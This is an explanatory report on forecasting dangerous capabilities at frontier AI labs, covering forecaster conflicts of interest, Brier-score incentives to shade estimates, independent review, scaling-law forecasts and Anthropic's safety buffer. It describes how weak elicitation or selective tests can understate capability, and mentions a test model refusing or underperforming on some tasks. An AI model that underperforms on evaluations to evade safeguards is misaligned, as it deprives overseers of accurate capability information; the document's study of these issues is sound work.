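# Keeping capability predictions independent of deployment commitments at frontier AI labs

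## What labs predict and why the forecasters may not be neutral

A capability prediction is a forecast of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will be able to do, made before anyone has finished building or testing it. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make these predictions partly for safety reasons, because a sufficiently capable model might help a novice make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks or speed up AI research itself. Since 2023 AI companies have published safety policies, most of which set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, named in advance, that call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which set capability thresholds.

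The people who make or approve capability predictions often work for the company that wants to sell the model. They may own shares in the company, and a launch may depend on what they predict. How much this matters varies over the life of a model, because they make predictions at several points and know more at some than at others.

### From the decision to train to the release

The earliest prediction comes before training, when a company commits money, staff and computing power to a model that nobody can yet test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called this stage "a fun guessing game". *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) quotes the remark as evidence of how little developers know in advance. A company can narrow the guess with a scaling law, a curve fitted to smaller models that relates training compute to performance. In a template policy for developers that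 have not reached the frontier, METR has the developer use scaling laws to forecast how much compute its models would need to exceed the thresholds. The forecast matters this early because somebody could steal a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, before any customer has used it. A company that waits for the finished model may learn too late that it needed better security.

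During training, the company saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, and runs capability evaluations on some of them, which test whether a model can do a dangerous task or a stand-in for one. According to METR, Microsoft checks leading indicators of ability during pre-training, at the end of pre-training and before deployment, and examines more deeply only those models that show frontier capabilities. OpenAI selects a checkpoint to assess during development if its own forecasts and threat models point to a possible severe risk before release, so a forecast helps determine whether OpenAI examines the unfinished model closely at all.

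In Barnett and Thiergart's account of early testing, evaluators work out how a future model could cause harm, identify precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, design tasks that stand in for those precursors, and try to get the current model to do them. If the model succeeds, the company stops until it has taken precautions. The plan depends on a safety buffer, the gap between the test result that triggers action and the level the company believes is dangerous. Nobody has a method for measuring this gap in advance. A model may cross it between two rounds of tests, or the precursor and the dangerous ability may arrive together because one improvement in training produced both. Anyone who passes a checkpoint as safe is therefore also forecasting how much capability the rest of training will add.

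When a company decides at final testing whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is still making a prediction, because it has to infer from a few days of substitute tasks what a determined attacker could achieve. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the September 2026 document describing the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic explained that it tests several snapshots and then bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. One threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In one exercise, five PhD-level biologists, paired with language-model experts, had 16 hours to develop approaches to resisting engineered pathogens. In another, the model worked on an RNA design problem for which 57 people had supplied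 the human benchmark. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the threshold, citing weakness at generating novel ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take expertise to catch. On the lower threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training, it wrote that it is difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model passes.

A company that releases a model because it scored low on a capability test is also predicting how far other people will raise that score. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do, and outsiders keep improving on it after the company has finished. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a cybersecurity benchmark. In the first run, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow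 flaws, a common kind of memory error. With better surrounding tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. A test can therefore prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. OpenAI accepts this in its own policy, where it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

### What pulls on the forecaster

A deployment commitment is anything that ties people to a release going ahead, such as a launch date, a contract, a revenue plan, pay or shares. A conditional safety commitment is a promise to add safeguards, delay or pause if a model crosses a threshold. Both can make a forecaster hope that the model stays below the threshold. People with a deployment commitment want the model released, while a conditional safety commitment creates work and expense if the model crosses the threshold, even if the company plans to use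 it only internally.

The two also reinforce each other. If finding that a model crosses a threshold had no consequences, a team with a launch next month could report it with little risk to the launch. Once the company has promised to hold back any model that crosses the threshold, the same finding puts the launch at risk. A firmer safety promise therefore creates a stronger temptation to find that the model has not crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the redrafting of Anthropic's policy, has described this kind of pressure. By METR's count, nine of the twelve companies had stated conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, so most of the policies create this temptation.

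What a lab gives up after a "yes" varies widely. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards caught some harmless requests and were triggered in under 5% of sessions. This irritates customers and loses some business. Anthropic gave up much more with Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release generally because of a "large increase in capabilities" and gave only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. These decisions are evidence against the claim that a frontier company always finds a reason to ship. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes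 that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though he concedes that commercial competition does drive a race to the bottom. Amodei has an interest in presenting the company this way, but the launches it gave up are a matter of record.

A company can make a conditional safety commitment less likely to bias its predictions by applying the required protections early. Anthropic treats its recent models as if they had crossed the lower weapons threshold and applies the matching protections to all of them, so concluding that the next model has crossed it would add almost no further burden. However, Anthropic noted in the Mythos 5.1 card that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the mitigations are already in place. That is sensible risk management, but it leaves a forecaster's question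 about that threshold without a firm answer.

Forecasts can also be biased upward. Labs have a commercial reason to predict strong results, because customers pay for capable models and investors fund labs they expect to build better ones. Anthropic told buyers on its launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more to move other companies toward safer practices if it leads the field, which gives even its safety-minded staff a strategic reason to want strong results. A forecaster at a frontier company may therefore be inclined to predict high general ability but low levels of the particular abilities that trigger safeguards. These biases do not necessarily cancel out, since different teams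 may produce the two sets of forecasts for different readers.

### Where bias can enter

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows five places where a preference for one answer can affect the result. It is the most closely documented case so far because an outside evaluator examined it and Anthropic discussed it in the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts the threshold as met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also counts it as met if they "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automated research and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two normal years' progress in one. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year,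 effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows ninefold, and at double the rate it would grow 81-fold. The other terms are less precise, because someone must decide what rate to expect without AI's help and how much of the speed-up comes from AI rather than from extra staff and hardware. Companies can also change a threshold's wording between a forecast and its test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), part of a series assessing the risks of all its models, lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report, including this one. Such a revision may well be an improvement, but it makes it unclear how to judge a forecast made against the old wording.

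A sharper definition is possible, but it is less relevant to forecasting capabilities. According to METR's comparison, xAI will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal benchmark. That threshold leaves little room for dispute. But the benchmark measures how often the model refuses, so it gives a forecaster little information about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

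Forecasters may also be biased in how they choose tests and other evidence. In a review of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The conclusion may still have been right, but a team that expects a reassuring answer may stop gathering evidence sooner than one that expects a worrying answer.

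It is harder for outsiders to see how much effort testers put into elicitation. A team short of time tries fewer prompts and builds weaker tools, so the model scores lower even though no one has falsified anything. Honest testers also have to make judgment calls. For some of the Mythos 5.1 biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and the company judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

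A forecaster can also shade a forecast, which means reporting a probability different from the one they believe in order to influence a decision. Companies seldom publish probabilities, so the closest observable evidence is the doubt they express or leave out. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the estimate but conveyed much less of the uncertainty. This is a milder fault than shading, but the missing uncertainty would have helped readers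 decide how worried to be.

The last place is resolution, when someone decides after the event whether a prediction came true. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward "not crossed". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it looked to her as though Anthropic had crossed it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that five days after the review, Anthropic amended its prospectus to state that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The day before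 the amendment, Anthropic had said in the card for its newest model that this model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall course. A forecaster who had put 30% on "Anthropic crosses the threshold by November" could claim success or failure depending on which document counted.

### The Brier score and what it can catch

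If forecasters have reasons to bias their predictions, one remedy is to score those predictions against what happens. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

The score normally rewards honesty, and a little algebra shows why. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and r the one she reports. By her own lights the event happens with probability p, costing her (1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, costing her r². Her expected loss is

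p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, and her report doesn't affect it. The term (r − p)² is zero when she reports what she believes and positive otherwise, so she does best to report honestly if nothing else is at stake.

Now suppose a company has promised to delay a launch if the forecast probability of crossing a threshold reaches 0.20, and the forecaster believes the probability is 0.30. Reporting 0.19 avoids the delay and raises her expected loss by (0.19 − 0.30)² = 0.0121. If she believes the probability is 0.21, the same report raises it by 0.0004.

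| Belief | Expected score if honest | Expected score when reporting 0.19 | Cost of shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.1659 | 0.1663 | 0.0004 |
| 0.30 | 0.2100 | 0.2221 | 0.0121 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.3461 | 0.0961 |
| 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.5941 | 0.5041 |

Suppose a forecaster receives a bonus of $100,000 minus $100,000 times the score. Shading the forecast then reduces the expected bonus by $1,210 if the forecaster's true estimate is 0.30, and by $40 if it is 0.21. A forecaster whose personal stake in the launch is worth more than that loss gains by shading. Because the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the true estimate and the reported one, it deters someone who privately thinks the danger is nearly certain but hardly affects someone whose estimate is just above the trigger, where a small, deniable adjustment changes the decision.

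Experience would correct the problem slowly, if at all. If a forecaster correctly believes the probability is 0.30 but reports 0.19, the event fails to happen about seven times in ten, and each time the shaded report scores better than the honest one would have (0.0361 against 0.09, where lower is better). An auditor could compare stated probabilities with how often the events occurred, but telling 0.19 from 0.30 with reasonable confidence takes about seventy resolved questions, and telling 0.19 from 0.21 takes well over a thousand. A company makes only a handful of threshold decisions a year. Barnett and Thiergart observed in 2024 that this kind of forecasting had no track record, and that there may not be many generations of models before dangerous ones arrive. If a company stops training because of a high forecast, nobody finds out whether the finished model would have crossed the threshold.

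Scoring forecasts doesn't work if the team that makes them also decides how they resolve. A team that reports a probability of 0.19 and always rules "not crossed" gets a Brier score of 0.0361 every time. An honest colleague who believes the probability is 0.30 and faces a neutral judge has an expected score of 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the less honest forecaster would rank higher.

### Four kinds of independence

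Independence in a forecast or review has at least four parts, and a forecaster can have some without the others.

Independence of reporting line depends on who can instruct, promote or dismiss the forecaster. The industry accepts this kind of independence in a modest form. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends an appropriate separation of duties between assessment and development teams "to increase objectivity". Separate teams may still answer to the same executive. Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to approve any deployment plans that depend on it. If the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with the risks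 that other developers pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's oversight bodies, must also approve.

Independence of pay means that the forecaster gains nothing from the release. Under Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers, no financial interest in the company may be held by the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their reporting chain. Close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff also disqualify a reviewer, and the company says it should avoid teams whose revenue depends entirely on it and similar firms. These terms do not cover the employees who write the first assessment. An employee could gain independence of reporting line by moving to a team far from the product side and still keep all her shares in the company.

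Independence of information concerns who chooses the evidence that a forecaster sees and may publish. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Reviewers with much deeper access can still be limited in what they publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the withheld material included capability predictions, in the form of forecasts of metrics for future models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment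 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review but made no redactions. However, they relied solely on the internal version of the report, which Anthropic had written.

Independence of resolution means that someone other than the forecaster and the forecaster's employer decides whether the prediction came true. It is the rarest of the four kinds of independence in the arrangements described here. METR could say that a crossing was plausible, but under the policy Anthropic determines whether the threshold has been met. Sealed forecasts, which fix the wording and the number before testing starts, would prevent later changes to the question, but a neutral judge would still need to decide the answer.

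## The GPT-4 predictions and later tests of scaling forecasts

OpenAI made something close to a sealed forecast for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Before training ended, its staff recorded predictions of the model's final loss and its performance on a set of programming problems. Both predictions were largely right, and they remain the best-known case of a frontier lab forecasting a model's performance before finishing it. OpenAI wanted to learn from small models whether the large one would work, because a training run of that size costs too much to repeat. It also said that having some sense of a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment", a passage quoted in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024).

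### How the GPT-4 predictions worked

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. If researchers train a series of models by one recipe and plot loss against training compute, the points lie close to a smooth curve. OpenAI used the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, b is a negative number and c is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. OpenAI's staff estimated a, b and c from small models and read off the value at GPT-4's compute. None of the small models had used more than a ten-thousandth of that compute. They made the prediction shortly after the run began, without looking at its partial results, and checked it on internal code that was not in the training data. The final loss landed very near the curve.

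The method can extrapolate so far because the removable part of the loss, aC^b, changes slowly and steadily over an enormous range of compute, so a few small runs can determine its curve. If b is −0.05, for example, ten times more compute multiplies this part of the loss by 0.89, and ten thousand times more multiplies it by 0.63.

The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI found that, averaged over a group of problems, the pass rate roughly followed

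−mean[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

with α and k positive. If the left side is 2 for a small model, its typical pass rate is about 14%. With k at 0.2, a thousand times more compute brings the left side down to 0.5 and the typical pass rate up to about 60%. These numbers are only an illustration, but a thousandfold is the real distance: no model in this fit had used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

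Because the log of zero is minus infinity, the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction closely matched the result. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

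The 15 problems that OpenAI left out matter more for safety than the 149 it kept. Dangerous abilities are often ones that smaller models do not show at all, and the method cannot predict those.

OpenAI also described a task on which the trend reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and judges whether the person was right to take it, given the odds at the time. Among smaller models, performance fell as size increased, apparently because the bet's outcome misled them. Extrapolating that trend would have suggested that GPT-4 would do even worse, but it did much better.

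### Registered predictions since 2023

OpenAI said it planned to register predictions across a range of capabilities before future large training runs, and that it hoped the practice would spread. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not since published a comparable set of forecasts with their results. They still make forecasts, as Anthropic's redacted forecasts for future models show.

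The clearest successor comes from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. Its Delphi series runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card for one member of the series, reports that a pre-registered forecast came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than the training run. In May 2026 the project repeated the exercise with a different kind of model, which has 129 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them at a time. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gave the forecast loss as 2.252, and the summary published with his post reports that the finished model had a lower loss.

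Engineers welcome a model that achieves a lower loss than forecast, but in a safety forecast, underestimating the model's capability would be a worse error than overestimating it. A forecaster scored only on whether the model does at least as well as predicted has a strong incentive to underestimate its performance.

Marin also forecasts benchmark scores. It first predicts how much probability a model will give to the right answer, then converts this into accuracy with a curve fitted to other groups' models. It uses two steps because Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOPs score near chance, even though the probability they give to the right answer improves smoothly.

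### Why a dangerous ability is harder to predict than loss

A model's loss reflects small improvements in how well it predicts each word, but its task score rises only when it gets a whole task right, which may almost never happen on hard tasks. If two models have true success rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, the first has a 90% chance of failing all of 100 attempts and the second a 99% chance, so both will probably score zero even though one is ten times better. More attempts would separate them, but attempts can be expensive. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model. A hundred attempts would therefore cost roughly $300,000 to $500,000 and might still produce no successes.

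Long tasks can also turn steady improvement into an apparent jump. If a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right, a model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time finishes fewer than one task in a thousand. At 90% per step it finishes 12%, and at 97% it finishes 54%. (This assumes that the steps are independent and that the model can't go back and repair a mistake.) For some tasks, a forecaster can predict the jump by measuring the steps separately, but this requires knowing the steps beforehand, and a capable model may find a route that the testers did not think of. This kind of arithmetic is one reason to believe Anthropic's admission that it could not confidently predict how large a safety buffer it needed.

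The scaling laws behind the GPT-4 and Delphi loss forecasts describe pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Labs then train the model further on instructions and human preferences, and increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this later training can shift task scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. Marin's Delphi models did not go through this later training. Users also add tools and let a model think for longer before it answers, and a curve of loss against training compute shows neither change.

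Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are an obvious example of a method that arrived after the trend had been drawn. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on its index of many benchmarks accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when these models appeared and labs turned more heavily to reinforcement learning. Progress on METR's measure of how long a task models can complete accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Extending the older trend of Epoch AI's index for two years would have predicted only a little over half of the gain that followed.

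All of these difficulties affect forecasts for agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. In early 2025 researchers compared six forecasting methods, checking each against the known scores of 38 existing models. Some methods predicted a score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it to a score. The researchers chose a method that used release date to predict a rating based on human comparisons of models' answers, then used that rating to predict the benchmark score. They forecast that by the beginning of 2026 ordinary agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the best agents would solve 87%. They worried that these forecasts were too conservative because the method didn't account for models thinking for longer.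 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, among the highest scorers when 2026 began, had reached 80.9%, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high.

That is a respectable result for a trend line. But the two forecasts, for the same date and the same test, differ by 33 points, mostly because they assume different degrees of agent specialisation and different amounts of effort to get the best out of the agent. A capability prediction that doesn't specify the elicitation leaves that whole range open until someone chooses the elicitation after the model exists.

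### How often forecasts of task scores hold up

Schaeffer and colleagues investigated where, in the calculation from a model's loss to its benchmark score, performance becomes harder to predict. They traced each step for multiple-choice questions, the simplest popular format. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the log of the probability it assigns to the correct answer tends to improve steadily with compute. To calculate accuracy, testers discard every continuation except the listed answers, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and mark the model right if the correct answer has the highest probability.

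Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong answer as well, which the usual scaling laws don't predict.

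Schaeffer and colleagues measured this loss of predictability with five families of open models, none above 13 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' scores followed their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions showed a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. After the rescaling only 40% did, and the switch to accuracy lowered the figure further. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern. Using Brier scores instead of accuracy did not restore the predictability. The mechanism is particular to multiple choice, so it does not apply to tasks such as breaking into a network, where an agent has no list of answers to choose from. Still, multiple-choice tests are the easiest to mark, and if forecasting is this hard for them,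 there is little reason to expect it to be easier for other tests.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, used published results on 46 tasks to check how often there is a usable trend, meaning that scores rise smoothly as loss falls. They found one on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered too widely to use, or showed no trend.

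Lourie and colleagues also found that small decisions about the set-up changed the trend, and sometimes reversed it, which bears more directly on the independence of forecasters. In one comparison, models trained on one collection of text looked better at conversational questions than models trained on another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. They also looked at ten tasks that two research projects had used, and showed three where the trends differed between the projects. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores in one project went up and down with scale, while those in the other followed a clean curve. The projects had differed in details such as the number of answer options.

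The 39% is not the chance that a frontier lab's next forecast will hold. The models were small, and at least one trend was missing only because they covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues say that their result describes current practice and that better techniques may overcome it. They do establish that a forecast depends heavily on the choices of the person who makes it. An analyst who prefers a low forecast can try different validation sets or question formats until one produces it, without reporting a false number.

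Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from what researchers hold constant. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), pretraining loss corresponds well to capability when the pretraining data stay the same, even if model size and architecture change. Yet *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. It adds that the assumptions behind most forecasting methods often fail in practice. Most methods need either a family of models trained at several scales or respectable scores from a broad range of models, and a lab that changes its data and architecture with each generation may have neither.

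Forecasts are more accurate when researchers control the training recipe. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, disputes the view that task scores cannot be predicted reliably. At a fixed ratio of training text to model size, its two-parameter law described accuracy as a function of training budget for models of up to 17 billion parameters. In another controlled experiment, with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, forecasters came within 2 points on four tasks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others. Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than single tasks, which helps in tracking general progress, as Google DeepMind does with its internal capability index. But thresholds concern particular abilities, and one ability can improve much faster than expected while the average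 rises as predicted.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the chosen curve with a neural network trained on the histories of openly published models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its detailed losses. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped law. Using a fixed network also removes one of the analyst's choices that Lourie and colleagues found so influential. But the network needs early scores from the model being forecast, so it is more useful at a checkpoint than before training, and it can't have learned from abilities that no earlier model had.

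The most promising answer to the problem of zeros is to make the test easier in a controlled way. van Adrichem and colleagues give models part of a worked solution, either its opening or a version with some of the words hidden, and raise the amount of help gradually. In a third version, a stronger model influences the choice of each word. Small models that score nothing unaided begin to succeed, and across these hinted tests accuracy rises smoothly with both help and scale. In its simplest form their law is

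accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where C is the logarithm of compute or of model size and H is the amount of help. Help and scale enter the same sum, so one can stand in for the other. Researchers fit the law to small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero and C to the size of the large model.

They tried this on the Delphi series with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute, they predicted its score to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when fitted to models with up to a tenth of the compute. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method's worst failure came when it had very little data. From two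 small models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100% on competition mathematics, but the true score was 12%.

These tests used existing models and answers the researchers could look up, and nobody had registered the forecasts. The result also depended on repeated training runs. When the researchers used a single run at each of the original Delphi sizes, the average error of the third version rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Few labs will train every small model three times for a forecast. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried hints on safety evaluations, though they consider it worthwhile. The method needs a verified solution to each problem, which is trivial to provide for grade-school mathematics. But no responsible lab would want to write down a complete worked solution for a biological weapon, so testers would have to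 use harmless stand-ins and argue that they resemble the real thing.

### What registration protects against

Once a forecast is on record, nobody can change it from 10% to 30% after seeing the result, or misremember having expected that result. But outsiders have to be able to check the record. OpenAI announced its GPT-4 predictions together with the outcomes, so readers had to take its word for when it had made them. Marin registered its forecast of 2.252 before launching the run. The record also has to include the test set-up, such as the prompts, tools and number of attempts. Otherwise, the lab can still choose among several true results later.

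A lab can build a perfect record by forecasting only what is easy to predict, such as loss or performance on programming problems that small models already solve occasionally. OpenAI was open about the problems it left out, but a company could register fifty forecasts of loss and general knowledge and get them all right without showing that it can predict whether a model could help someone build a weapon. To prevent this, someone other than the forecaster would have to choose the questions.

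Selective publication is just as hard to rule out. Suppose a lab seals five forecasts of the same score, each from a different curve and each with a 30% chance of landing within five points. If the forecast errors are independent, the chance that at least one lands that close is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Curves fitted to the same data have correlated errors, so the true chance would be lower. But a lab that revealed only its most accurate forecast would still look much more skilful than it was, so readers need to know how many it sealed.

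Even if a forecast is sealed, a team that predicted a low score can make it come true by putting too little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities during the test.

The GPT-4 predictions were also made under unusually favorable conditions. OpenAI had not yet published a policy under which a high forecast could delay a release, and engineers who got the loss wrong would have wasted the company's money, so everyone involved wanted an accurate number. No one inside the company naturally has a similar incentive to forecast that a model will cross a weapons threshold. The 2023 success is good evidence that the technique works for some quantities, but very weak evidence of how the same people would forecast if the answer could stop a launch.

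## Anthropic's safety buffer and forecasting clause, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, was meant to work even if nobody could forecast when a model would become dangerous (Anthropic, 2023). Staff would test models each time they grew by a set amount, using tests designed to give an early warning. If a model triggered the warning before the right protections were ready, the company would pause training.

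Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed its models at the time in ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. ASL-3 required security that non-state attackers were unlikely to defeat, and safeguards that world-class experts had tried and failed to get past.

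### How the buffer worked

Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were supposed to trigger early enough to leave a safety buffer, so that a model that only just triggered them would need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous.

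Take a model that falls just short of the warning line. It can grow 4x before the next compute-based test, and since 6/4 = 1.5, it would then still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. Now suppose that in the same period somebody finds a better way to prompt the model, worth as much as doubling its compute (an invented figure). The total gain is 4 × 2 = 8x, and the buffer is gone before anyone tests again. If g is the growth in effective compute since the last test and e is the gain from better elicitation, the buffer holds only while

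g × e < 6

When g reaches 4, e has to stay below 1.5. Anthropic also meant the buffer to let training continue while staff ran the tests, so growth during testing used up the same margin.

The buffer reduced the need for forecasts but did not remove it. To place a test six times below the danger level, testers have to know how scores rise with compute, and forecasts of task scores are much less reliable than forecasts of loss. For autonomy, Anthropic gave numerical thresholds. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it triggered the warning if it passed half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. One example was writing a simple worm that spreads a language model across undefended machines. Counting a single success in ten is cautious, since a model that succeeds on only 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of passing. Anthropic called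 the 50% threshold conservative and said the threshold implemented the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting 50% with a factor of six.

Anthropic listed only five tasks, as placeholders, so the result also depended on luck. A model able to pass 60% of all tasks of this kind would have a 32% chance of passing two or fewer of the five and staying below the line. A commenter raised this problem under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside critique of the policy's second version.

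The first version did make it hard to change the threshold after a bad result. If a model triggered the tests and the protections weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop training. If it decided that the tests had been too cautious, it had to write new ones and update the policy before continuing, and the board had to approve the update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. That promise directly addressed deployment commitments, because managers who have budgeted for a delay have less reason to hope for a low test score.

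Besides the tests, Anthropic promised to make internal forecasts before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. The forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board but did not commit the company to any action, so staff had little reason to skew them, but executives were free to ignore them.

### The compliance review of October 2024

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own policy, and its page of policy updates lists four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026), including that the most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. They were late because the teams had used the extra time to improve their elicitation, which matters more than the short delay itself. Anthropic concluded that the three-month interval encouraged rushed testing and extended the interval to six months.

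The second shortfall was that staff had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which Anthropic considered ambiguous on this point. The third was that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts.

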